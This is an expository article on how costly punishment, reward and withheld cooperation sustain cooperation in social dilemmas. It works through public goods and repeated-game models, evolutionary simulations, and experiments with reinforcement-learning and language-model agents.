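# Punishment, reward and reciprocity among learning agents

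## Free riders, punishers and the games that model them

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by not cooperating, but all of them do worse if nobody cooperates. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, give the example of a public park. Leaving rubbish behind after a picnic is easier than carrying it home, but if everybody does so, the park is soon not worth visiting. A free rider benefits from others' cooperation without contributing, like someone who litters but still enjoys the lawn that others keep clean.

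Artificial agents can be in the same position. A self-driving car in dense traffic gains when other cars make room for it and loses a little time whenever it makes room for them. Many such agents learn how to treat free riders in training, but their builders still shape that behaviour through the actions they make available, the rewards they train on and the instructions they give. Builders therefore have to decide whether an agent should accept a loss to punish free riders, accept a loss to reward those who cooperate, or only withhold its own cooperation.

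### Five responses to a free rider

An agent that meets a free rider can ignore it and carry on as before. This doesn't lower the agent's own payoff any further, but free riding pays off as much as it did. The agent can also stop cooperating, either by defecting in response or by leaving, without separately punishing the free rider.

In costly punishment, an agent gives up some of its own payoff to lower another's. *Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) describes the usual laboratory form. After everyone has seen who contributed, a player may pay a fee to fine another player. The experimenter keeps the fine, so the punisher gets nothing back. In reward, an agent gives up some of its payoff to raise the payoff of those who cooperated.

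The remaining option is to leave punishment to an institution. Under pool punishment, members pay in advance for a body that fines free riders on their behalf. Institutions can also develop from members' habits. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of file-sharing networks, where users might at first refuse to share with those who do not share. The operators can later build this refusal into the software, which then slows the service of anyone who contributes nothing.

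Researchers do not always distinguish withheld cooperation from costly punishment. In the theory of repeated games, to "punish" commonly means to stop cooperating. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the word this way for agents that switch to a "punishment policy" once they detect a defection. Studies of this kind test whether the prospect of losing a partner's cooperation deters an agent from defecting. Experiments on costly punishment give agents a separate action that lowers both their own payoff and a free rider's. They test whether any agent will use it, and what happens to the group if some do. Evidence that withheld cooperation works is therefore not evidence that costly punishment does, or the reverse.

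### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the social dilemma for two players, each of whom cooperates or defects. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player gains 0.5 by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated.

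Clifton states the general conditions for a two-player social dilemma in terms of four payoffs. Each player gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S (so that cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other), and if at least one of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) is positive. Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, but only fear is positive in Stag Hunt. This difference matters for punishment. If an agent defects purely because it expects others to defect, good reason to expect cooperation is enough to make it cooperate without a fine.

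The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, cooperate and defect, so players cannot use costly punishment. Defecting is the most harmful thing a player can do to the other, and it also earns the highest payoff in a single round. "Punishment" in an unmodified prisoner's dilemma therefore means withholding cooperation. Whether it works depends on the players meeting again, so that defecting in one round can reduce the defector's payoff in a later one.

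### The public goods game

Larger groups need another model. In a public goods game each of n players receives an endowment E and contributes some part of it, cᵢ, to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed:

payoff of player i = E − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Each token a player puts in the pot returns r/n to that player and r to the group as a whole. The game is a social dilemma when r is between 1 and n, because each contribution leaves the group with more and the contributor with less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* accordingly describes collective action as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

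Pfattheicher and Keller used a version common to many other experiments, with four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to its owner. If all four players contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 tokens and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, each player receives 24 from the pot, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44, which is 12 more than the free rider would have had by contributing. This gain is the same whatever the others do, because a player who holds back 20 tokens keeps those 20 and receives 8 fewer from the pot.

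Withholding cooperation works differently in this game than it does between two players. Suppose one of the three contributors stops contributing in protest. The free rider drops from 44 to 36, but the two remaining contributors drop from 24 to 16, and the protester rises from 24 to 36. The sanction benefits the agent that imposes it and hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider. Sigmund asks of a group with one cooperator and one cheater in it, "whom do you reciprocate with?" Costly punishment has an advantage here because a fine can target one player.

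### What it costs to make free riding unprofitable

The cost of a fine to the punisher depends on its leverage, the amount the target loses for each unit the punisher spends. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* treats leverage as an adjustable parameter. Pfattheicher and Keller set it at 3, so a punisher who spent 2 tokens took 6 from the target.

At a leverage of 3, the other players can cancel the free rider's gain of 12 tokens by spending a total of 4. Spending more than 4 makes free riding a losing choice for an agent that foresees the fine. At a leverage of 1, they would have to spend just over 12 to deter it.

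| Outcome | Free rider | Contributors | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | – | 32 each | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 each | – | 80 |
| One free rider, no punishment | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| One free rider, two contributors spend 2 tokens each on punishment | 32 | 22, 22 and 24 | 100 |

Even after the fine, the free rider has more than anyone else in the group. A fine of 12 deters an agent that compares its payoff with what it would have earned by contributing, but it may not deter agents that copy whoever is doing best, as they do in many evolutionary models. To bring the free rider's payoff down to their own, the three contributors would have to spend 7.5 tokens between them, which would leave all four players with 21.5.

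Punishment also destroys wealth, because the 4 tokens that the punishers spend and the 12 that the free rider loses all leave the group. Reward with a leverage of 3 creates wealth, since 4 tokens spent become 12 received. But to make contributing as attractive as free riding, somebody must spend 4 tokens on every contributor in every round, or 16 a round in a fully cooperative group. A credible threat of punishment costs nothing in a round when everyone contributes. The cost of an institution falls between the two. A levy of 1 token from each of the four members would fund a fine of 12, but the members would owe it even in rounds with nobody to fine.

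### The second-order free rider

In the last row of the table, the two contributors who paid for the punishment ended with 22 tokens each, while the third contributor, who did not punish, ended with 24. That player is a second-order free rider, one who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others. Deterring free riders is itself a public good, as *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains, so it invites free riding too. If every contributor waits for another to pay, nobody punishes and the original free rider keeps the 44 tokens.

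How much this problem matters depends on whether the group stays together. If it does, and the fine persuades the free rider to contribute from then on, each of the others earns 32 a round instead of 24. Even a contributor who paid all 4 tokens alone recovers them in the next round. Punishing is then profitable, though a player gains more if someone else does it. If the players change groups after each round, the benefit goes to strangers and the punisher doesn't recover the tokens. Pfattheicher and Keller reshuffled their groups this way, and three-quarters of their 182 participants still punished at least once.

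Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, compared how well cooperation holds up at the two levels and found it surprisingly robust at the second. One reason may be that punishing costs less than contributing. In the example, a full contribution to the pot costs a player 12 tokens net, while a one-third share in punishing one free rider costs about 1.3. But an agent that learns only from its own payoff still has an incentive to avoid even this small cost.

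### Two kinds of learning agent

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns what it observes into an action, and at first the actions are close to random. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such programs in a shared environment, each on its own reward. The agents aren't told the rules of a social dilemma and learn how it works from their rewards, over thousands of games. In DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, two agents moved about a small world collecting apples, and either could fire a beam that removed the other for a while. When apples were plentiful, the agents learned to leave each other alone. As apples grew scarce, they fired more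 often, to keep the remaining apples for themselves. DeepMind classed this as defection, although the beam looks like a tool for punishment because it harms the target and brings the user no direct reward. Experimenters who add a harmful action to a game therefore cannot assume that agents will use it against free riders.

A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses its actions from a text description of the game. It has usually finished training before play starts, so anything it "learns" during a game comes from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three agents received the rules, worked examples of the payoffs and the full history before each round, and a program converted their written replies into "Contribute" or "Keep". *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used the same game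 as the worked example above, over ten rounds and with a punishment stage. Its prompt told each agent to maximise its own score and to answer in a fixed format, giving its reasoning first and then a whole number from 0 to 20. This wording is part of the experimental design, because an agent told to care only about its score is in a different position from one told only that it is playing a game. A model trained on accounts of these experiments may also reproduce what people did in them without working out any incentive. Converting text into moves adds another risk, which *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) lists among the caveats to its punishment results.

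Findings about language models do not carry over to reinforcement learners, or vice versa. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested language models and a simple reinforcement learner on the same games. In a repeated dilemma, the reinforcement learner cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds, which is within the human range, but none of the language models' cooperation rates fell within that range.

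### How the question reached AI research

Clifton's text, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020 as its research agenda, was mainly concerned with destructive conflict among very powerful AI systems. Clifton listed as an open question whether training agents together would lead them to bargain as people do, including by giving up some of their own payoff to punish those who seem to act unfairly, and how this would affect their ability to settle disputes peacefully. Clifton also noted that the comparison with human evolution might fail because artificial agents may be able to inspect part of one another's workings. Agents that can verify each other's intentions might need fines less, though they might also make more credible threats.

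*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* followed in December 2020 with a wider programme, covering how agents understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. In their chapter on the field's possible harms, Dafoe and colleagues call punishment "often critical for sustaining cooperation". They discuss it there because an agent that is good at punishing has many of the abilities it needs to coerce others.

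A self-interested agent and a planner who wants the whole population to do well can disagree about punishment in both directions. In a group of four that stays together, a contributor who spends 4 tokens to reform a free rider is ahead after one more round. The planner also counts the free rider's losses, which brings the total cost to 16 tokens. The reform gains the population 12 tokens a round, so it takes two rounds to recover that cost. With one round left, the agent may therefore punish when the planner would rather it did not. But if the group is about to disband and the free rider will go on to join others, the planner may want a punishment that no individual has any reason to pay for.

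## What threats and promises can sustain in repeated games

Players can repay each other's help or harm only if they meet again, and the donation game shows how likely another meeting must be for this to matter. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses it as the basic model of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate, which gives the other player a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the cooperator. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses c and the defector gets b. Setting b at 1.5 and c at 0.5 reproduces the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of Dafoe and colleagues.

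### How likely the next round must be

Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability w, and that one player uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting for ever after. A partner who always cooperates earns b − c a round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A partner who defects at once earns b in that round and nothing later. Cooperating is at least as good when

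(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

With the payoffs above, the chance of another round must be at least one third, because cooperating gives up c now to secure b in the next round, if there is one. The same formula holds if the game never ends but players care less about later rounds. Then w is the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's.

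Grim trigger is the harshest way to withhold cooperation, but the much milder tit-for-tat works just as well here. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that Anatol Rapoport proposed the strategy and that it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating saves c in the first round and loses b in the second. The partner gains nothing by this if wb ≥ c, the same condition as before. Lengthening the punishment beyond one lost benefit therefore doesn't make cooperation possible with a less patient partner.

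### How one mistake spreads

Tit-for-tat has a serious weakness when players make mistakes. In the table below, both players use it, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 4 | Defects, copying B | Cooperates, copying A | 1.5, −0.5 |
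| 5 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | −0.5, 1.5 |

When two players both use tit-for-tat, one accidental defection makes them take turns retaliating until another mistake occurs, though neither is trying to exploit the other. Each then averages 0.5 a round instead of 1. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation, because the player due to retaliate cooperates, or to start mutual defection, because the player due to cooperate defects. Over a very long game with rare mistakes that are equally likely in either direction, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change these shares, because it delays recovery as much as it delays the breakdown of cooperation.

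A player using generous tit-for-tat still answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with some probability x and cooperates anyway. In the table, B would then cooperate in round 3 with probability x, and there would be no retaliation. If B retaliated, A would cooperate in round 4 with the same probability, ending the quarrel there. The average number of retaliations after a mistake is (1 − x)/x.

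Too much forgiveness invites exploitation, so x has an upper limit. A defection saves the defector c and lowers the chance that the partner cooperates next time from 1 to x, at an expected loss of (1 − x)b. In a long game, defecting doesn't pay as long as (1 − x)b ≥ c, and this gives

x ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b at 1.5 and c at 0.5, a player can forgive up to two in three defections, and at that limit a mistake leads to half a retaliation on average. LaPorte and colleagues cite general conditions for stable cooperation that cover every strategy that looks back one round, and these give the same limit in this case. At the limit, a partner earns the same by defecting as by cooperating, so a cautious designer would keep forgiveness somewhat below it. In shorter games the limit is lower, at 1 − c/(wb), and it falls to zero when w is only just high enough for cooperation.

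Forgiveness can also follow a fixed rule. A player using tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and so ignores isolated mistakes but never punishes a partner who defects every other round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a deterministic rule that corrects mistakes without exposing its user to this kind of repeated exploitation.

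Grim trigger does worst under noise, since a single accident ends cooperation permanently. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared it with limited retaliation in games where players can revise their planned moves at random moments before a deadline. When players made mistakes at 2 per cent of these opportunities, the payoff from limited retaliation stayed fairly stable as the games grew longer, while that from grim trigger fell drastically. But forgiveness cannot sustain cooperation when there is too much noise. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), where players move in turn and 26 simple strategies compete, higher error rates made populations much less likely to settle on cooperation.

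### The folk theorem

The threat of lost cooperation can support much more than full cooperation between two players. According to the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, if the players are patient enough. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) states the two requirements. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some pattern of play produces them, and individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the basic proof, everyone follows the pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to this lowest payoff from then on.

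In the donation game, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least zero by refusing to cooperate. Suppose B cooperates in every round and A in only two out of five. With b at 1.5 and c at 0.5, A averages 1.3 a round and B averages 0.1. If both are patient enough, B's best response is to keep cooperating, because A threatens to stop cooperating altogether if B defects, which would leave B with nothing. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium.

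Fines widen the range of sustainable outcomes further because they lower the minimum payoff a player can be held to. In the four-player public goods game, a group could adopt a rule that everyone throws away 5 tokens a round and anyone who refuses is fined 6. Players would lose less by obeying than by refusing, although the rule benefits nobody. Effective punishment is therefore no evidence that the behaviour it enforces is beneficial.

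The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach, which is a practical problem for algorithms that learn such strategies. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) criticises the standard theory for ruling out almost no behaviour and for making predictions that require every player to know the exact discount factor and to know that the others know it. The paper instead studies strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors, so that a small error about a player's patience doesn't invalidate the result.

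If both players of a prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they defect in every round. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so both defect in it. Since that outcome is settled, defecting in the round before can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that cooperation can last for most of a long game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy" and will carry out a threat even when it doesn't pay. Unfortunately, different kinds of craziness support different outcomes, so the theory again permits nearly any outcome.

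### Making a threat worth carrying out

A threat deters only if the target expects the punisher to carry it out. Game theorists capture this with subgame perfection, the requirement that each player's strategy be a best reply after every history, including those the strategies are meant to prevent.

Tit-for-tat nearly always fails this test in the donation game. Suppose B has just defected by mistake and A must decide whether to retaliate. Retaliating starts the alternation, in which A receives b in one round and loses c in the next. Forgiving gives A b − c in every round. Retaliating is at least as good as forgiving only if w ≤ c/b, but cooperation requires w ≥ c/b. Unless w = c/b, any future long enough to make cooperation worthwhile also makes retaliating worse than forgiving. An agent that worked out its best move afresh in each round would forgive the defection, and a partner who foresaw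 this could go on defecting.

The University of Helsinki's *Repeated games Lecture 10* (2005) points out that the usual version of grim trigger fails once a player defects, because it requires that player to go back to cooperating with a partner who will now defect for ever. A small change fixes this by having both players defect after any defection, including their own, so that neither can gain by doing anything else.

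Costly punishment is harder to sustain because it hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the target can keep a payoff of zero while the punisher loses 2 a round. The punisher will do this only under threat of a longer punishment, which somebody else must have a reason to carry out. Each level of punishment requires more patience than the one below it, and with any discounting the threats eventually fail because penalties in the distant future count for too little.

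The way out is a punishment that ends in a return to cooperation, on condition that everyone carries it out. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot scheme. Abreu developed it for cartels in a paper of 1986, and *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes the main results. After a firm breaks the agreement, all the firms produce so much that they all suffer. If everyone takes part, the cartel resumes, and if anyone holds back, the price war is repeated. The chapter on cartels in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* gives the conditions for a one-round stick. Let v be a player's payoff in a cooperative round and s the payoff in a punishment round. The scheme holds if

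- the gain from defecting in a cooperative round is at most w(v − s), and
- the gain from shirking in a punishment round is at most w(v − s).

The difference between tomorrow's reward and tomorrow's punishment therefore has to outweigh both temptations. In the donation game the punishment is one round of mutual defection, and the scheme works if w ≥ c/(b − c), which is one half with the payoffs used here. Win-stay, lose-shift produces exactly this behaviour. Players using it repeat their last move if it gave a good payoff and change it if it didn't, so after a mistake both defect once and then both cooperate.

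In the public goods game, adding a fine can make a one-round punishment strong enough to sustain cooperation. In the four-player example used earlier, each player earns 32 in a cooperative round and can gain 12 more by free riding. If the punishment is one round without contributions, each player earns 20 in that round. This is 12 less than under cooperation, which is too small a loss to deter free riding for any w below 1. If each player also spends 1 token in the punishment round to take 3 from a neighbour, each earns 16, and the scheme holds if w is at least three quarters. Nobody refuses to pay for the fine, because refusing would save 1 token but bring another round of punishment.

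Punishment need not fall on everyone. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players can sustain every outcome possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by using one fixed punishment for each player, whatever that player did wrong. A player who resists the punishment can be deterred by restarting it. For fines, this suggests a rule that members fine whoever last failed in a duty to contribute or to fine. Suppose the member whose turn it is must spend 4 tokens to take 12 from a free rider, and will lose 12 in the next round for not doing so. Fining is the better choice if 12w ≥ 4, where w is the weight the member puts on the next round relative to this one. In general, w must be at least one divided by the leverage, which is the number of tokens taken per token spent. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin instead use a bonus,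 giving those who carry out a punishment slightly more in every later round.

In theory this solves the second-order free-rider problem, but only if the group's members can see who failed to punish as well as who failed to contribute, agree on whose turn it was, and resist the temptation to call the punishment off. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that threats which hurt the punisher are implausible if the players can talk after a defection. Two players facing a round of mutual defection would both rather skip it, and if they can be expected to skip it, the threat deters neither of them. The paper shows that in many games this strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

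Withholding cooperation can avoid the problem when there are only two players. The player who defected can make amends by cooperating once while the partner defects. The partner earns 1.5 in that round instead of 1, so has no reason to waive the punishment, and the offender accepts it as long as w ≥ c/b. A fine does not compensate the punisher in this way unless someone adds compensation.

### What threats and rewards cost to keep up

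A threat costs nothing in a group where everyone contributes, while rewards cost the most there, so the comparison between them depends on how many players defect. Take a population of n players, a share q of whom defect, and suppose that defecting gains each of them g. To cancel this gain, somebody must either take g from every defector or give g to every cooperator. If both instruments have the same leverage L, the costs in each round are

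punishing: q × n × g/L  
rewarding: (1 − q) × n × g/L

If punishment and reward have equal leverage, they cost the same when half the population defects. Punishment is cheaper below that share, and reward is cheaper above it. If the leverages differ, the costs are equal when the share of defectors equals the leverage of punishment divided by the sum of the two leverages. For example, fines with a leverage of 3 are cheaper than rewards with a leverage of 1 until three quarters of the population defects.

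The table applies this to 100 players in groups of four, with a 12-token gain from free riding and a leverage of 3. The last two columns include everyone's gains and losses from the sanction itself, but not from any later change in behaviour.

| Free riders | Cost of fines | Cost of rewards | Wealth change, fines | Wealth change, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | +800 |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | −160 | +720 |
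| 50 | 200 | 200 | −800 | +400 |
| 90 | 360 | 40 | −1,440 | +80 |

As more agents cooperate, punishers give up less of their own payoff and rewarders give up more. A builder who wanted only to minimize these losses might therefore start with rewards in a population of defectors and switch to threats once most agents cooperate.

Rewards do better in the wealth columns, though, because fines destroy wealth while these rewards create it. Even in a fully cooperative population, where the threat costs nothing, the rewards leave players 800 tokens a round better off. The gain depends entirely on the leverage. At a leverage of 1, a reward only moves wealth between players, and below 1 it wastes some.

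A reward with leverage above 1 is another donation game, in which the rewarder gives up 4 to give another player 12. Players gain if everyone rewards, but each would rather receive than give. Like any donation game, it can sustain itself when w ≥ c/b, which here means w ≥ 1/3. Players keep rewarding because others might otherwise stop rewarding them, so even rewards between peers rely on a threat to withhold cooperation.

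The zero in the first row also holds only if nobody makes mistakes. If punishers wrongly fine two contributors in every hundred, the population loses 32 tokens every round. Agents that learn only by trial and error also have to experience some fines before the threat can affect them, so they lose tokens while they learn.

In *When Punishment Pays*, Roberts (2013) notes that experimenters widely use a ratio of one to three between the punisher's loss and the target's, without justifying it. He doubts that punishers could always achieve such high leverage outside the laboratory. If neither side is stronger, the target can retaliate, and Roberts suggests that each side will then have lost about the same amount, giving a leverage of 1.

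### Pairs and groups

Between two players, costly punishment adds little to withholding cooperation. The partner who withholds saves the cost of cooperating, c, the defector loses the benefit, b, and nobody else is affected. *Direct Reciprocity with Costly Punishment* (Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2009) adds a third action, paying to punish, to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and examines every strategy that responds to the partner's last move. When cooperating costs more than punishing, the only cooperative equilibrium is generous tit-for-tat, which never uses costly punishment. When cooperating costs less, there are infinitely many cooperative equilibria and some include costly punishment, but generous tit-for-tat still did better in simulated evolution.

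In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing in protest hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider, which is why, according to Roberts, reciprocity breaks down in groups larger than two. The problem is worse in larger groups. In the group of four, the free rider loses 8 tokens from the protest, and two of the three people hurt are bystanders. In a group of sixteen with the same multiplication factor, the free rider loses only 2 tokens, and fourteen of the fifteen people hurt are bystanders.

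In a public goods group of four, the threat that everyone will permanently stop contributing after the first defection deters free riding when patience (w) is at least 0.5. The required w rises with group size but never passes 0.625, so patience alone doesn't explain why cooperation is hard to sustain. For cartels, the MIT chapter shows that the patience needed for this kind of threat to work approaches its maximum as the number of firms grows.

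Mistakes are a bigger threat to a large public goods group than to a small one. If each player accidentally fails to contribute 2 per cent of the time, the first accident takes about 25 rounds on average in a pair, five or six in a group of ten, and one or two in a group of fifty. A large group that stops contributing after any defection will therefore not cooperate for long. If it instead tolerates a few defections each round, that many players can free ride every round without consequence.

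A fine avoids this choice because it leaves the other contributions in place. The punisher can also gain overall if the target responds by contributing. Roberts calculates the return for groups of three in which contributions are doubled and a punisher gives up 1 to impose a loss of 3. Each unit given up returns 6 to the punisher through the target's later contributions, if enough rounds remain. The return is still 2 when each unit given up imposes a loss of only 1.

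The ability to treat one player differently from the rest also matters for the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a three-player game in which all players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can be punished or rewarded alone. The theorem fails in this game however patient the players are.

The case for fines in groups is strongest for goods that everyone receives or nobody does, such as clean air. In many groups, though, members deal with each other in pairs. Users of a file-sharing network, for example, can refuse to share with one person and carry on sharing with everyone else. If players know how others have behaved, they can target defectors as precisely by withholding cooperation as by imposing fines. *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) studied players who meet new partners and know them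 by reputation. Costly punishment led to an efficient outcome in only a small range of conditions. In most cases the population did better when its members refused to help those who had defected.

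## Evolutionary models of who pays to punish

In the theory of repeated games, players work out whether a punishment is worth carrying out. In evolutionary models, each player has a fixed strategy, plays it against others in the population, and sometimes copies another player, favouring those with high payoffs. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy (a mutation). Strategies with higher payoffs than their rivals spread, regardless of their effect on the group. Artificial agents usually learn in other ways, but García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, expect similar results for selfish agents that share a learning algorithm, because the mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile work through payoffs.

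### Cooperators, defectors and punishers

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, drew groups of five at random from a population of 100 to play a public goods game. Contributing costs 1, and the game triples each contribution and splits it among the five, so everyone in the group receives 0.6 and the contributor is 0.4 worse off. Cooperators contribute and defectors don't. Punishers contribute and then pay 0.3 for each defector in the group to fine that defector 1. In a group with C cooperators, D defectors and P punishers, the payoffs are

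cooperator: 0.6(C + P) − 1  
defector: 0.6(C + P) − P  
punisher: 0.6(C + P) − 1 − 0.3D

A punisher earns what a cooperator earns, minus 0.3 for every defector in the group. While any defectors remain in the population, cooperators do better on average and gradually replace punishers. Once the defectors have gone, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so selection favors neither and the number of punishers drifts by chance. *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons* reports this drift in simulations where every agent had evolved to cooperate. If punishers become too scarce, defectors can return. A defector saves 0.4 by not contributing and faces four other players, so in a large population the expected fine is too small to deter defection once fewer than one contributor in ten punishes.

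When punishers are common, defectors cannot spread. A lone defector among four punishers ends with −1.6, while punishers in groups without a defector earn 2 each. But a lone punisher among four defectors also ends with −1.6, while the defectors it fines get −0.4 each and defectors in other groups get 0, so nobody has much reason to copy the punisher. In a large population of only these two types, punishers earn more than defectors once they make up about 31 per cent. So the model can explain why punishment persists for a while, but not how it begins. With all three strategies and rare mutations, Hauert and colleagues found that the population spent almost all its time in defection, even if everyone started as a punisher.

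### Fining cooperators who don't punish

If punishers also penalise cooperators who don't punish, those cooperators lose their advantage. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that such a rule can be stable in sizable groups. As with the folk theorem, however, the behaviour that punishment enforces need not be useful, and the title of their paper refers to "the evolution of cooperation (or anything else)". *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of practices that punishment can stabilise.

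Fining non-punishers also does little to get punishment started, since a rare punisher would have even more people to fine. When Hauert and colleagues added these fines to their model, the results hardly changed, because punishers can be told apart from other cooperators only in groups with defectors, and with rare mutations the population seldom contained all three types at once. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* adds that people do not really seem to punish non-punishers.

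Henrich and Boyd (2001) relied on conformity instead. Punishers are at only a small disadvantage when there are few defectors, and a tendency to copy whatever is common can outweigh it. But conformity protects defection just as well when most players defect.

### Benefits to the group and to the punisher

A group whose members all contribute earns 2 per member, while a group of defectors earns nothing. If successful groups expand or other groups copy them, punishers can spread with their group despite earning slightly less than its cooperators. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) addresses a limit of earlier models, in which altruistic cooperation among unrelated individuals was stable only in small groups. Competition between groups can support punishment more easily than cooperation alone because punishers lose less as defectors become rarer. In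 the example above, a cooperator earns 0.4 less than a defector however few defectors there are, but if one player in a hundred defects, a punisher earns on average only 0.012 less than a cooperator.

Competition between groups also helps with the "anything else" problem, because groups with useful rules do better than groups with harmful ones. This competition doesn't require war or extinction, since people can also imitate successful groups or move to them. But it works only if groups stay different for long enough, and imitation and migration both make them more alike. Roberts objects that a benefit to the group cannot explain why people punish in experiments where punishing leaves the group poorer, and that these models do not explain how punishment first becomes established.

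Roberts's own explanation is that punishers benefit directly when defectors respond to fines by contributing. In his simulations, punishers could invade a population that started with only defectors who never punished. They did not take over completely, because once somebody in a group punishes, the others can benefit without punishing. The population settles at a mixture in which the share of punishers is one minus the ratio of the cost of punishing to the benefit it brings the punisher. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, about two thirds of the population punishes. The explanation requires groups that stay together and defectors who can change their behaviour, and Roberts did not allow anyone to punish cooperators.

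Punishers could also wait until others will join them. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a model that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles published in 2010, in which punishing is advantageous if enough members of the group do it together. Roberts doubts that this solves much, since players who can agree to punish could have agreed to cooperate.

Punishing may also be less of a disadvantage than it appears if success depends on doing better than others. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, simulated agents whose contributions, readiness to punish and preferences all evolved. The agents came to dislike doing worse than others relative to what they had contributed, and they punished about as much as people do in experiments, even in one-off encounters. The same researchers' *An Evolutionary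 Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* measures an agent's fitness as the sum of the differences between its payoff and those of the other group members. In a group of four, an agent that spends 1 on a fine falls 1 further behind each of the three others. If the target loses 3, the punisher's fitness stays the same. In larger groups the same fine lowers the punisher's fitness, so this argument applies best to agents that compete within small groups.

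### The freedom to stay out

Hauert and colleagues solved the starting problem by adding loners, who stay out of the game and receive a safe payoff of 1. This is better than the 0 everyone earns when all defect, but worse than the 2 everyone earns when all contribute. Loners therefore spread in a population of defectors. When most players stay out, the groups that still form are small, and in a group of two each contribution returns 1.5 to the contributor, which is more than they put in. Contributors then spread, and groups grow until defecting is again more profitable than contributing. Punishers have a chance to establish themselves while groups are small and there are few defectors to fine.

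The table gives the percentage of time that the population spent with nearly everyone using each strategy.

| Strategies available | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loners | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| No punishers | – | 39 | 13 | 48 |
| All four | 72 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| All four, and punishers also fine loners | 40 | 24 | 8 | 28 |

Forcing players to take part therefore made cooperation less likely, and so did fining those who stayed out. Hauert and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary participation is of little help for goods that nobody can opt out of, such as a stable climate. Even in the voluntary game, drift occasionally replaces punishers with cooperators who do not punish, which allows defectors to return.

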